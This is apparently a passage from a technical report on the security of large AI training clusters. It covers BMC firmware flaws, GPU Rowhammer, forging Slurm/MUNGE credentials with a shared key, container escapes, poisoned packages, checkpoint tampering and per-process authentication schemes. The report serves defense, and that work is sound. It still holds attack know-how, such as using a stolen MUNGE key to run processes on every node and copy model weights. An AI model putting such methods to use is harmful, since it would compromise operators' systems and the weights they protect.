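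Eclypsium also describes a destructive version, in which the attacker makes every server on the management segment restart endlessly. The operator might have to restore the machines before they work again. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that GPU clouds can have thousands of servers on shared management networks, so an attacker who compromises one BMC may be able to reach other systems.

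AMI's fix had to go through the server makers before operators could install it, and installing it takes a server out of service. For a large training run, the lost time is far smaller than what an operator risks by postponing the update. Stopping the whole example job for half an hour would use up 8,192 accelerator-hours, or about 0.02 percent of a 90-day run.

More such updates are likely. Moore used language models to help analyze 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in a month. He confirmed 123 vulnerabilities and rated 23 of them critical or high. Most are useful only to someone who can already log in, but four chains of flaws, in software from three vendors, give administrator rights to an attacker who has no password. With the new findings included, an attacker could easily take over 29 percent of the devices in his internal sample without a password,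 up from 8 percent. These devices belong to ordinary corporate networks, and the share in AI clusters may be higher or lower.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

An attacker can also exploit the physics of a memory chip, without touching its firmware. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of bits many times in quick succession drains charge from the neighboring rows, and a bit there can flip before the chip next refreshes it. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been publicly known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it for the first time on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory. They flipped eight bits across four of the card's memory banks.

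A single bit flip can ruin a model. In the 16-bit format that the group attacked, five bits of each number encode a power of two. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The group attacked five image classifiers, making up to 50 attempts on each and flipping a bit in a different weight each time. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 percent to less than 0.5 percent. Flips in the less significant bits of a weight made almost no difference.

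Those models had finished training. In the example job, each rank receives fresh weights after every step, so a flip in its working copy would corrupt one step's gradients and then disappear, while a flip in the optimizer's copy would persist. Many training programs use a format with eight exponent bits, in which the same flip multiplies a weight by more than 10³⁸. An operator would almost certainly notice an error that large, so a saboteur would need to flip a less damaging bit.

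The usual defense is error-correcting code (ECC) memory. The A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit and detect two. With three flips, it may change the wrong bit without reporting an error. ECC would have corrected all eight flips in the *GPUHammer* tests, and NVIDIA recommends it. It takes up about 6.5 percent of the card's memory, and in those tests it cut memory bandwidth by up to 12 percent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent.

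*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is not enough to protect this card from bit flips. Three earlier attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had used bit flips to gain administrator rights on the host, but only with ECC off. *GPUThor* used a more intense access pattern and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 in the first study. In the banks tested, 387 double flips and two triple flips each fell within a single 16-byte block.

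With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until a reset. Lin and colleagues also used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory a GPU program may access, which gave an ordinary program administrator rights on the host. Finding suitable bits took four days, but flipping them to gain unrestricted access to memory took less than two minutes. One version of the attack worked even with the IOMMU enabled.

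In a training cluster, gaining administrator rights on the host would matter more than damaging the weights. A malicious package inside a rank can already send false gradients, but it has only the user's rights. With administrator rights, it could try to reprogram the node's devices or give itself a BMC account.

However, large training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither study produced flips on the HBM cards it tested. The first study's cards included NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip. HBM could still be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* notes that error correction inside newer memory chips can hide single flips, and that the A100 may need a different access pattern. Rowhammer is therefore a proven threat to some workstation GPUs, but it remains a conjecture for the chips in a job like the example.

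### Signed updates, secure boot and recovery

Manufacturers protect firmware mainly with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the device uses the matching public key to reject anything the manufacturer did not sign. Secure boot repeats this check whenever the machine starts. Code or hardware that nobody can change, called the root of trust, checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Measured boot instead records what the machine loaded, so that another machine can check that record through attestation.

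Moore found several ways around such checks. One vendor's update process used only a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not forgery, because anyone can compute it. Another vendor's device read the public key from a file that an attacker could replace. Elsewhere, a malformed image could exploit a memory error in the program that was checking it. He also found BMCs that restore their settings from an unsigned file. An attacker could use such a file to install a program that ran with full rights at every start and survived a reset. Checking the firmware's signature would not have detected this program, because the firmware was unchanged.

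A valid signature shows who released the firmware but not whether it is safe. AMI had released the software with the login flaw, so a signature check would have accepted it. An attacker may also be able to install an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the device blocks downgrades. Secure Boot also depends on settings, which NVIDIA's team could change from the BMC.

Recovery is difficult because operators usually rely on a device to update its own firmware. iLOBleed, a malicious program found on HPE's BMCs in 2021, exploited this by faking firmware updates while remaining installed. It could also wipe the server's disks. A separate chip can rewrite the flash without relying on the infected software. A technician with a programming tool can do the same, but at 15 minutes per node, the example's 2,048 nodes would take 512 hours.

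### Evidence of supply-chain attacks

The clearest evidence concerns suppliers' mistakes, which many customers inherit. More than a dozen manufacturers use AMI's software. Supermicro used one fixed key to encrypt the passwords stored on its BMCs, and anyone can extract that key from the public firmware and decrypt a copied password database. Eclypsium says that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, so an operator who installs 2,048 new nodes may start with known flaws in all of them.

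There is less evidence of deliberate tampering with hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that hostile states target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, but the incidents they cite all involve software and models. Moore lists a counterfeit part on the management bus as one place an attacker could work from, but describes no actual case. Petrie and Aarne's scenario, in which a hostile state plants small errors in accelerators, is also conjecture.

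A deliberate defect in a chip would be hard to rule out. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many chips with accidental defects already escape the manufacturers' tests. A deliberate defect that appeared only when the chip processed particular data could escape them too.

### What a process inside the job could notice

A rank is an ordinary program that gets information about its node through software that an intruder at a lower level may control. According to Moore, even the operating system cannot detect a BMC reading the host's memory. InfoQ points out that security programs on the host cannot detect this either, because they run above the BMC. A rank may be able to query a device's firmware version, but infected firmware can return a false one.

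A rank could detect some side effects, such as a restart of its node or steps that take longer than before. If the operator compares the rank's results with those of another node, a mismatch may reveal sabotage. On NVIDIA GPUs, an ordinary program can also read how many memory errors ECC has corrected, and a sudden rise may indicate Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues caution in *GPUThor* that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops. The GPU also replaces damaged rows only after errors it has detected, so a triple bit flip that ECC has wrongly "repaired" does not show up as a replaced row.

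All these signs can also have innocent causes. An intruder who uses a BMC or network card only to copy weights may produce none of them.

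## Compromise of the scheduler and the services every node relies on

An intruder who wants to compromise more than one node can attack the software that every node relies on. The scheduler starts processes on all 2,048 nodes of the example job, and those nodes load their programs, libraries and checkpoints from a few shared services.

### How Slurm starts a job

Slurm, the scheduler common in HPC and in AI clusters built on the same pattern, consists mainly of a controller in the management zone and a background program called slurmd on every compute node.

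The *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes how the controller and slurmd, the daemon on each node, start a job. The user asks the controller for nodes. The controller records the user's account, chooses the nodes and returns a signed credential that lists what the job may use. The user's own command then sends this credential and the program's name to slurmd on the first node, which checks the signature and forwards the request to the other nodes. Each slurmd starts a helper that prepares the connections between ranks, switches to the user's account and launches the ranks.

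The controller takes no direct part in the launch, so that it doesn't become a bottleneck, and each node must therefore check the credential to determine whether the controller approved the request. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* recommends running the controller under an ordinary service account. But slurmd on each node has to run as root, the account with unrestricted rights, because it starts processes for other users. An attacker who takes over the controller's account may have few rights on that machine but can still send commands to a root process on 2,048 others.

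An attacker can also get a job approved with a stolen login. The intruders who broke into European supercomputers in May 2020 used stolen credentials for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to remote machines. The incident response team of EGI, a federation of European computing centers, reported that the intruders used these credentials to move from one center to the next and mined cryptocurrency. Researchers often have accounts at several centers, so one stolen key can give access to more than one machine. The operators of ARCHER, the British national supercomputer in Edinburgh, replaced all users' passwords and SSH keys. An attacker could have used the same logins to copy data.

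### MUNGE and its shared key

Slurm's components must identify the user who sent a request. By default they rely on MUNGE, an authentication service that runs on every host. According to MUNGE's documentation, a process asks the local service for a credential, which contains the user's account and group numbers. The service encrypts the credential and adds a code computed from its contents and a secret key. The recipient passes the credential to the MUNGE service on its own host, which checks the code, the expiry time and whether that host has seen the credential before. This service can't detect whether another host has already accepted the credential, so Slurm's designers named the intended nodes inside the request.

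All hosts share one secret key, which MUNGE uses both to make credentials and to check them, so any host that can check a credential can also make one for any user. Public-key signatures, like those on firmware, avoid this problem because the key that checks them can't make them. In Slurm's original design, the controller signed job credentials with its own private key. In the MUNGE setup that SchedMD now documents, job credentials also depend on the shared key, so someone who steals that key could presumably approve jobs in the controller's name.

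An intruder who gains root on one node of the example job can read the key and use it to forge a credential for the researcher who owns the job. Slurm lets only the owner's account start more processes on a job's nodes, and the forged credential satisfies that rule. The intruder can then start a process beside the ranks on all 2,048 nodes, with the same rights as the ranks, which extends his access from 31 GB of weights to all 2 TB. The firewall at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which compares the accounts at the two ends of a connection, would allow these processes to connect. He could also forge a credential for root. SchedMD warns that people with root on a workstation that submits jobs "could run jobs as root on the cluster".

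A key copied to this many nodes is likely to leak. If each of the 2,048 nodes had a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking its copy, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 87 percent. This figure is only a rough guide, because the nodes run identical software and several would probably leak the key together.

### A 20-year-old flaw

Until early 2026, a memory error in MUNGE let a user without root access on a host extract the part of the key that protects credentials against forgery. Dunlap (2026) disclosed the error on February 10 in *CVE-2026-25506*. Lazard (2026), in *Pwning Supercomputers*, reports that it was about 20 years old and was found after a customer asked for a security review of its HPC system. Samuel (2026), in *Munge (used by Slurm and others) CVE*, notes that other software also relies on MUNGE, including some versions of the PBS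 scheduler, a monitoring system and a container tool.

Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, knew of no attacks. This is weak reassurance, because a credential made with the real key looks genuine to the host that checks it.

The developers of MUNGE and Slurm gave different advice about replacing the key after installing the fix. MUNGE's advisory warns that a stolen key still works on a patched system and tells sites to schedule a time to replace it, which means stopping the service on all nodes. Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development at NVIDIA, told sites to treat the flaw as if it gave local users root access. But he advised against replacing the key if they patched promptly, because Slurm has no safe way to replace it while the cluster is running.

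Wickberg's advice suits a cluster where hundreds of people have jobs in progress. It suits the example job less well, because that job stops about every three hours anyway and the operator could replace the key during a stop. If this added ten minutes, the job would lose 2,731 accelerator-hours, or less than 0.01 percent of a 90-day run.

### What Slurm's newer options change

Slurm's own alternative to MUNGE, auth/slurm, has been available since version 23.11 and did not have the 2026 flaw. According to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, it also needs one key shared by all hosts. It signs with HS256, which uses the same key to create and check signatures, so a leaked key is as dangerous as a leaked MUNGE key. SchedMD also requires a shared key for Slurm on Kubernetes.

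Recovery from a leak is easier, however. Since version 24.05, hosts can hold several keys with expiry dates, and administrators can change keys without restarting the whole cluster at once. A site that wants to move from MUNGE to auth/slurm must first stop all its jobs or let them finish.

Slurm can also encrypt its internal traffic with TLS. SchedMD's *TLS* describes how the controller gets its own private key and a certificate signed by a common authority. Each slurmd can have its own pair too. An intruder who copied one node's private key could pose as that node but not as the controller.

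Encrypting Slurm's connections does not solve the problem of the shared key. Slurm still uses MUNGE or auth/slurm to identify the user, and users' commands need only the certificate authority's public certificate to connect. Someone with the shared key could presumably still send requests in any user's name.

### Flaws in Slurm itself

SchedMD released fixes for several more flaws in Slurm on September 2, 2026. One was in sbcast, a command that copies a file to the nodes of a job. A user could alter the list of groups in the request and write a file where he lacked permission, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*. Wickberg's *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* adds that Slurm skipped the credential check when sbcast copied shared libraries. Another flaw let an operator, a role with limited administrative rights, alter the accounts of full administrators. An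 earlier flaw, CVE-2025-43904, may have let attackers make themselves administrators, according to Ubuntu's *USN-8236-1*.

SchedMD told customers with support contracts about the September flaws two weeks before it published them. UC Davis HPC's *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026) describes one such update, for which the university set aside ten hours and kept jobs from starting if they would overlap with the restart. The example job would lose 163,840 accelerator-hours if it sat idle for ten hours, or about 0.5 percent of a 90-day run. A company with a single large job could probably finish the update much sooner.

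### Kubernetes

AI data centers increasingly use Kubernetes to manage containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A user asks the Kubernetes API server to run a pod, a group of one or more containers on the same node. A scheduler picks the node, and an agent there called the kubelet, which runs as root, starts the containers. The API server stores passwords and other secrets in a database, along with the cluster's intended state, so anyone who can write to the database controls every node.

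Kubernetes normally gives each node's kubelet its own certificate, whereas Slurm with MUNGE depends on one key that all nodes share. Under a standard restriction, a kubelet can change only its own node's record and the pods assigned to that node, and can read only the secrets those pods use. An intruder on one node therefore can't automatically start programs on the others.

How far an intruder with root on a node can reach into the cluster depends on what else runs on that node. Operators often run monitoring and networking agents on every node, and the intruder can take those agents' access tokens. If an agent has permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, the intruder can use its token to do the same.

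A component with too many rights can also expose the cluster to an attacker who has not captured a node. In March 2025, the Kubernetes project disclosed CVE-2025-1974, a flaw in ingress-nginx, which many sites use to route outside requests into a cluster. Anyone on the pods' internal network could run code in this component without logging in. In a default installation, the component could read every secret in the cluster. A malicious package in a single training process might have exploited the flaw if the process could reach that network.

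### Ray

Ray is a framework that distributes Python programs over many machines, and AI developers use it for work such as data preparation and reinforcement learning. Its head node assigns the work, and it often runs on top of Slurm or Kubernetes.

By default, Ray's head node accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it. Security researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it intended Ray for closed networks. PyTorch's developers make the same argument about its distributed features.

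Many operators had not closed their networks. In March 2024, the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, which had begun by September 2023. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on exposed clusters and found passwords and access tokens there. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, in which the attackers used captured clusters to find and attack new victims. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but these were possible targets, and the count is weak evidence of how many the attackers captured.

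Anyscale added a token check to Ray in version 2.52, in late 2025, but left it off by default. The check would have stopped most of the attacks that Oligo described, because it blocks anyone without the token. However, all nodes of a Ray cluster use the same token, so an intruder who takes over one node can still send work to the rest.

### Escape from a container

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but all containers on a node share the host's operating system kernel. Programs that use accelerators also need the host's drivers, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes available inside the container. The toolkit does part of this work as root on the host while handling an image that a stranger may have built.

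Researchers at the security company Wiz found two flaws in the toolkit that could let a malicious image gain root on the host. NVIDIA rated the severity of both 9.0 out of 10. In the first, CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked a file before using it, and a malicious image could change the file in between. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete, and the company had to issue another in February 2025. In the second, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz disclosed in July 2025, a helper program on the host accepted settings from the image.

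On a shared node, a container escape exposes the other tenants' data. The example job doesn't share its nodes, but it is still at risk because every host in the cluster has the same MUNGE key. If another team runs a malicious image for a small test elsewhere in the cluster, the image's author could escape the container, copy the key from the host and start processes on the training nodes.

### Images and libraries

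The scheduler starts a malicious library inside the job, so the library doesn't need to escape. The attack on PyTorch in December 2022 worked this way. PyTorch's nightly test version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to the public index of Python packages, and the installer gave priority to the public one.

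People who installed the nightly version of PyTorch on Linux with Python's standard installer between December 25 and December 30 got the malicious package. It collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out disguised as domain name lookups, which many firewalls allow. The stable version did not contain the package, so large production runs may not have been affected. Guo and Tomlinson also cite NullBulge, a criminal group that in 2024 poisoned code repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

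An operator can build an image once, test it and record its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Nodes then reject any image with a different hash. Loading an image by a name such as "latest" does not give this protection, because whoever controls the image server can assign that name to a different image. If the example job loaded its image by name at every start, a replaced image would reach all 16,384 ranks at the next restart, probably within a few hours. A hash does not help if the malicious package was already in the image when the operator built it.

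### Shared storage and checkpoints

An intruder may also be able to change what the nodes load from storage. Guo and colleagues write that operators cannot effectively separate administrator rights over HPC storage from those over the machines that use it. They add that the management zone often has its own file system for operating system images and settings. Someone who can write to that file system can alter each node the next time it starts.

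Storage is also an easy target for someone who wants to stop a job. Guo and colleagues note that a legitimate request to list a directory with millions of files can make a parallel file system unavailable. An intruder with an ordinary account could do this deliberately and have a plausible excuse.

Checkpoints carry a more serious risk, because loading one can run code. PyTorch has long saved them with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can call functions. A malicious file can therefore run its author's code with the permissions of whoever loads it. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded only numerical arrays and a few other simple types. Developers could turn on this restriction in earlier versions, but a vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, let malicious files bypass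 it in versions up to 2.5.1.

Another format, safetensors, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and is common for finished weights. A training checkpoint also has to record the optimizer's state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, and many programs still save some of this with pickle.

A safe format prevents a checkpoint from running code, but an attacker can still change its numbers. In the example job, all 32 copies of the model start from the same saved weights, so one changed file affects every copy. The attacker can change any of the one trillion weights, whereas an intruder on one node updates only 488 million. Krum would not detect the change because the copies agree with one another, and an extra copy that repeats another's work would not reveal it because both start from the altered weights. A small, well-chosen change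 might not produce a visible jump in the loss.

Hashes can detect such changes and take little time to compute. At 14 bytes per parameter, enough for the weights and a common optimizer's state, a full checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model is 14 TB. Divided among 16,384 ranks, that is 0.85 GB per rank. If each rank can hash 1 GB a second, the check takes less than a second.

The operator has to keep checkpoint hashes where an intruder with access to the storage can't replace them. The record should include the step number, or an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint whose hash is still valid. Checking the hashes can reveal changes made after the ranks wrote the file, but not false weights that a compromised rank wrote into it.

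An attacker could also delete the checkpoints and then stop the job. On the last day of a 90-day run, this would destroy nearly three months of work. Keeping copies in storage that the cluster can write to but not erase would limit the loss to the work done since the last copy. One 14 TB copy a day for the whole run would take up about 1.3 petabytes, and deleting most of the older copies would reduce that greatly.

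### Clearing a node for the next job

When a job ends, slurmd signals the job's processes to stop, waits, and then kills any that remain. It then runs an operator-defined script called the Epilog and reports to the controller. SchedMD warns that processes the user started outside Slurm's control may still be running unless the script kills them. The script also has to clear accelerator memory and remove temporary files, leftover containers and any keys the job stored on the node.

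An accelerator that can write 3 TB a second can overwrite 80 GB of memory in less than 30 milliseconds. But accelerators also have small, fast memories inside their processing units, and these can leak data too. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, an attack on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, among others. The attack let one program read data that another had left in this internal memory, and the researchers used it to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. They found no such leak on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested.

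Guo and Tomlinson report that some data centers let several tenants share one accelerator. This makes cleaning harder, because the operator has to clear one tenant's share while the others are still computing.

The example job's nodes need cleaning during the run as well as at the end. When the operator replaces a faulty node, the old node may still have 31 GB of weights in memory, and the fault may prevent the Epilog from running. The operator should keep such a node out of service until a restart or a technician has cleared it. Since the node runs its own Epilog, an intruder with root can report a successful cleanup that never happened. Restarting the node from a trusted image is safer, though malicious firmware would survive it.

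### The scheduler's reach and a node's reach

According to SchedMD, the controller cancels all queued and running jobs if it starts without access to its saved records. An intruder with the controller's account could therefore end the example job without accessing a compute node. The controller can also run plugins that change job requests as they arrive, so an altered plugin could add something to every job that users submit.

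| What an attacker can do | From one node of the example job | From the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights | 31 GB, or more if the node can read checkpoints | All 2 TB, by starting processes on the job's nodes |
| Change results | Its own contributions and the 488 million weights it updates | Anything, by changing the program that every rank runs |
| Stop work | The job, until the operator removes the node | Every job in the cluster |
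| Escape a comparison between nodes | Difficult if another machine repeats the work | Easy if both machines run the same altered program |

In a cluster that uses MUNGE, the difference between the two columns may be small, because anyone with root on one node can read the shared key. The difference is larger in Kubernetes if the operator restricts what the agents on each node may do. In either system, an intruder on the scheduler may also be able to reach the BMCs through the management network.

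Keys for individual ranks would not by themselves limit the damage from a compromised scheduler. The scheduler decides which processes run, and the service that issues their identities would normally rely on the scheduler's list of them. An attacker who controlled the scheduler could start his own process, assign it a rank and obtain a valid identity for it. To prevent this, the issuer would need evidence that the scheduler can't produce, such as the job owner's signature on the exact program to run.

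## Whether every process can be authenticated at scale

Authenticating each of the 16,384 ranks in the example job involves three tasks. Someone has to vouch for each rank's name, ranks that exchange data have to agree on keys, and the receiver has to check every message. The first two happen mostly when the job starts, so they can be fairly slow. The message checks have to keep up with the network, and in one gradient exchange each rank sends 7.6 GB, or about 1.9 million packets of 4,096 bytes.

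### Who vouches for a rank

A rank's identity usually consists of a secret private key and a certificate. The certificate is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to, for example, rank 517 of a certain job. Any peer that trusts the signer can check the certificate without contacting the signer. It is harder for the signer to verify that a process is rank 517 before signing its certificate.

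The scheduler is best placed to identify each process because it chose the nodes and started the processes. Slurm already sends each node a credential that lists what a job may use. An operator could extend this so that the background program on each node also requests a certificate for every rank it launches. This needs little new software, but the identities would be only as trustworthy as the scheduler.

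Kerberos, a login system that many universities and companies use, relies on a central server that shares a secret with each user and service. When one party wants to contact another, the server gives it a ticket that contains a fresh key for the two of them and that only the intended recipient can open. Sites normally register people and services, so all ranks of the example job would have the name of the researcher who started it. An administrator could register each rank separately, but the server would then have to issue a ticket for every pair that communicates. Issuing tickets for all possible pairs would take 3.7 hours at 10,000 tickets a second. Tickets also expire, often within a day, so a long job needs a stored secret to get new ones, and an intruder could copy that secret.

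Cloud companies face a similar problem with services that start and stop all day. Many use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs. In SPIRE, its best-known implementation, an agent on each node looks up which account, container or program file a process belongs to. If these details match an entry that an administrator has registered, the process gets a certificate that lasts one hour by default. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) notes that container clusters often authenticate both ends of the connections between services. Per-process authentication is routine for ordinary web services. In a training job, however, the agent would find eight copies of the same program under one account, so the launcher would still have to supply each copy's rank.

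Issuing the certificates takes little computation. A single processor core can make more than 10,000 signatures a second with a common modern method, so it could sign certificates for 16,384 ranks in less than two seconds. If every rank renewed its certificate every half hour, the server would sign about nine a second.

The example job restarts about every three hours, or 720 times in 90 days. If each start brings new certificates, the run uses 11.8 million of them. The job needs new ones because a rank number can move to another node. For example, when the operator replaces a suspicious node, rank 517 might move to a spare. If the old certificate is valid for a day, the removed node could still pose as rank 517 through the next eight restarts. The certificate should therefore also state which start of the job it belongs to, and peers should refuse certificates from earlier starts. The software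 that restarts the job at night needs standing permission to request identities, so an intruder who takes over that software can request them too.

All these systems rely on software on the node. An intruder with root can copy the private keys of all eight ranks there, so eight identities protect against him no better than one. Separate identities within a node help mainly against an attacker who controls a single process but lacks root. An operator could therefore start with one identity per node, which would cut the possible pairs from 134 million to 2.1 million. With attestation, the issuer could also require evidence of what software the node runs.

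### How many keys the ranks need

If every rank shared a separate key with every other, the job would need 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 keys. Each rank would hold 16,383 of them, which take up 524 KB at 32 bytes each. That is very little for a server but a lot for a network card, which needs the right key as soon as a packet arrives. The card's fast on-chip memory is small and also holds other information about connections and memory regions. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly from Google, describes how performance drops sharply when a large workload overfills this memory, because the card has to fetch entries from the host's memory as it needs them.

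Most ranks communicate with only a few others. In the example job, a rank exchanges activations with its counterparts in the previous and next pipeline stages, and gradients with two neighbors in a ring of 32. Its tensor-parallel peers are on the same node and use NVLink, so it needs keys for at most four network peers, or 128 bytes. The whole job has 16,128 pipeline links and 16,384 ring links, so 32,512 pairs need keys, or 0.02 percent of the pairs in the full mesh. If the ranks combine gradients in a binary tree instead of a ring, each has at most three peers in the tree, a parent and two children.

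Expert parallelism requires more keys. The developer spreads the model's many alternative blocks, called experts, over the ranks. The model sends each token to only a few experts, but the choice depends on the token, so any rank in the group may have to send data to any other, a pattern called an all-to-all exchange. In a group of 256 ranks, each rank needs 255 keys, or about 8 KB. If the example job consisted of 64 such groups, it would have about 2.1 million pairs. A rank would need all 16,383 keys only if the group covered the whole job.

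Two ranks with certificates can agree on a key when they first connect, as a browser and a website do under TLS, so nobody has to distribute these keys in advance. Each rank creates a temporary key pair, signs the public key with its long-term private key, and sends the signed public key to the other. Each then combines its own temporary private key with the other's temporary public key. Both get the same secret, which an eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys cannot compute.

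If this exchange takes half a millisecond of processor time on each side, a rank with four peers uses two milliseconds at each start. A rank with 16,383 peers uses about eight seconds, which is less than 0.1 percent of the three hours between restarts. Rank 0 may have to perform that many exchanges anyway, because every other rank contacts it at start-up. Processor time for identities and key agreement is therefore a weak argument against authenticating every process.

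### What one stolen key exposes

An operator can avoid storing many keys by giving every rank the same one. The shared key takes up 32 bytes regardless of the job's size, and ranks that already have it can communicate without first agreeing on a key. But it has the same weakness as the keys used by MUNGE and NCCL's optional encryption. An attacker who copies it from one node can pose as any rank and read any of the group's traffic that he intercepts.

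Ranks can also derive keys from a master secret. A key derivation function computes a key from the secret and some context, such as the sender's address. The same inputs always give the same key, so a card can recompute it when a packet arrives instead of storing it. Nobody can recover the master secret from a derived key.

Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026) propose deriving keys from a root key in cloud services, HPC and AI clusters, because storing a key for every flow can strain a card's memory. Their paper, *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, is an unfinished draft for an internet standard. They warn that a stolen root key can expose everything derived from it, and that operators should consider how far the damage would spread when many nodes share one. An attacker can also record a valid packet and send it again, and a receiver that keeps little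 information about each sender may not recognize the copy. The draft leaves this problem to each operator.

How much an attacker gains by capturing a rank depends on who holds the master secret. If every rank holds it, the attacker can derive any other rank's key. If each receiver instead keeps its own secret and gives each sender only the key derived for that sender, the attacker can use only the captured rank's access.

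| Arrangement | What a rank stores for 16,383 peers | What an intruder gains by capturing one rank |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each pair | 16,383 keys, 524 KB | The rank's own traffic; he can pose only as that rank |
| One key for the group | One key, 32 bytes | Any group traffic he can intercept; he can pose as any rank |
| Derived keys, with the master secret on every rank | One secret, 32 bytes | The same as with a group key |
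| Derived keys, with a different master secret for each receiver | One secret for receiving, and one key per peer for sending | The rank's own traffic; he can pose only as that rank |

### Checking every packet

Once two ranks share a key, they can protect their packets with authenticated encryption, which hides the data and proves that someone with the key sent it. The sender encrypts the data with the key and a nonce, a number that it must never use twice with that key. It computes a 16-byte tag from the key, the encrypted data and the packet's header. The receiver recomputes the tag and drops the packet if the two differ, as they will if anyone has changed the protected parts. Switches can still read the header to route the packet. An attacker who knows the rkey, the sequence number and every other number in an RDMA packet still cannot produce a valid tag without the encryption key.

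If a sender using AES-GCM, the usual method, repeats a nonce under the same key, an eavesdropper can learn how the two messages differ and may be able to forge tags. Ranks that share a key must therefore avoid reusing each other's nonces as well as their own.

On a packet with 4,096 bytes of data, the tag adds 0.4 percent to the traffic. In the example job, each rank would send about 30 MB more in each gradient exchange, adding 0.6 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. The computation is a greater burden because some part of the node has to encrypt and decrypt data as fast as the network carries it. This work also adds delay, and the card needs memory for each connection's key and counter.

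The host's processor can do the encryption, as it does in MPI libraries such as ES-MPICH2 and CryptMPI. The library encrypts each message before sending it and decrypts it on arrival, so the network card does not have to change. CryptMPI divides large messages among several processor cores to keep up with the network.

Encrypting messages on the processor can work for a simulation whose data is already in main memory, but it suits training poorly because gradients would have to leave the accelerator and pass through the processor on both sides. If one core encrypts or decrypts 5 GB a second, a 50 GB/s link needs ten cores for sending and ten for receiving, so a node with eight ranks would need 160 cores. The ranks in a ring also have to decrypt each partial sum before adding to it, then encrypt the result.

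Encrypting in software also gives up some protection, because the RDMA card has already stored a packet by the time a program finds that its tag is bad. With RDMA, the card itself has to check the tag.

### sRDMA, 1RMA and PSP

*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) moves authentication into the network card. The application gives the card a key for each connection and chooses whether the card authenticates only the packet header, authenticates the whole packet, or authenticates the whole packet and encrypts the data.

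RDMA's 24-bit sequence numbers are too short to serve as nonces. A card that sends 200 million packets a second uses up all 16.8 million of them in about 80 milliseconds. Taranov and colleagues therefore had both cards keep 64-bit counters, which would last almost 3,000 years at that rate, but send only the last 24 bits. Because the packets arrive in order, the receiver can work out the other 40 bits.

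sRDMA stores a 16-byte key and a 10-byte counter for each connection, which adds up to 426 KB for 16,383 peers. The network card can instead derive all the keys from one 16-byte key for the protection domain, but the counters would still take up 164 KB.

In the later talk *sRDMA*, Taranov (2021) compares the same design with IPsec. The operating system sets IPsec's rules for each remote address, while the application sets sRDMA's rules for each connection. IPsec therefore identifies a machine, but sRDMA can distinguish between two processes on that machine. This would prevent an ordinary user from injecting packets into another user's connection, which was possible despite IPsec.

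The prototype ran on a programmable card with eight ARM cores, so its performance is a poor guide to what a 400-gigabit card could do.

*1RMA* replaces the rkey with a cryptographic proof. Suppose rank 5 needs access to a region of rank 517's memory. Rank 517 chooses a secret key for the region. Rank 5 sends an encrypted request with its address, its process number and the type of operation it wants. Rank 517 derives a new key from the region's key and these details, then sends it back encrypted. Rank 5's card uses the derived key to sign its requests, and rank 517's card derives the same key again to check them.

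The derived key never appears in the packets that read or write memory. Another process on rank 5's node cannot use a stolen copy, because the card adds the process number to each request and ordinary programs cannot change that number. Rank 517's card needs to store only one key per memory region, however many ranks use the region.

Singhvi and colleagues report that the card encrypted all transfers at 100 gigabits a second and up to 100 million operations a second, while the supporting software used half a processor core. By 2020, Google had deployed the card in its production data centers. Changing a region's key made the region unavailable for less than a microsecond. A write takes an extra round trip because the receiving card fetches the data from the sender, but this exchange also protects against replays.

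Google also designed PSP, which protects individual connections and needs little memory on the receiving card. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, each card has a device key that nobody should be able to read out of the hardware. The card derives the key for an incoming connection from the device key and information in the packet header. Sending still requires a stored key for each connection, but the host can keep these keys in main memory and supply them with the data.

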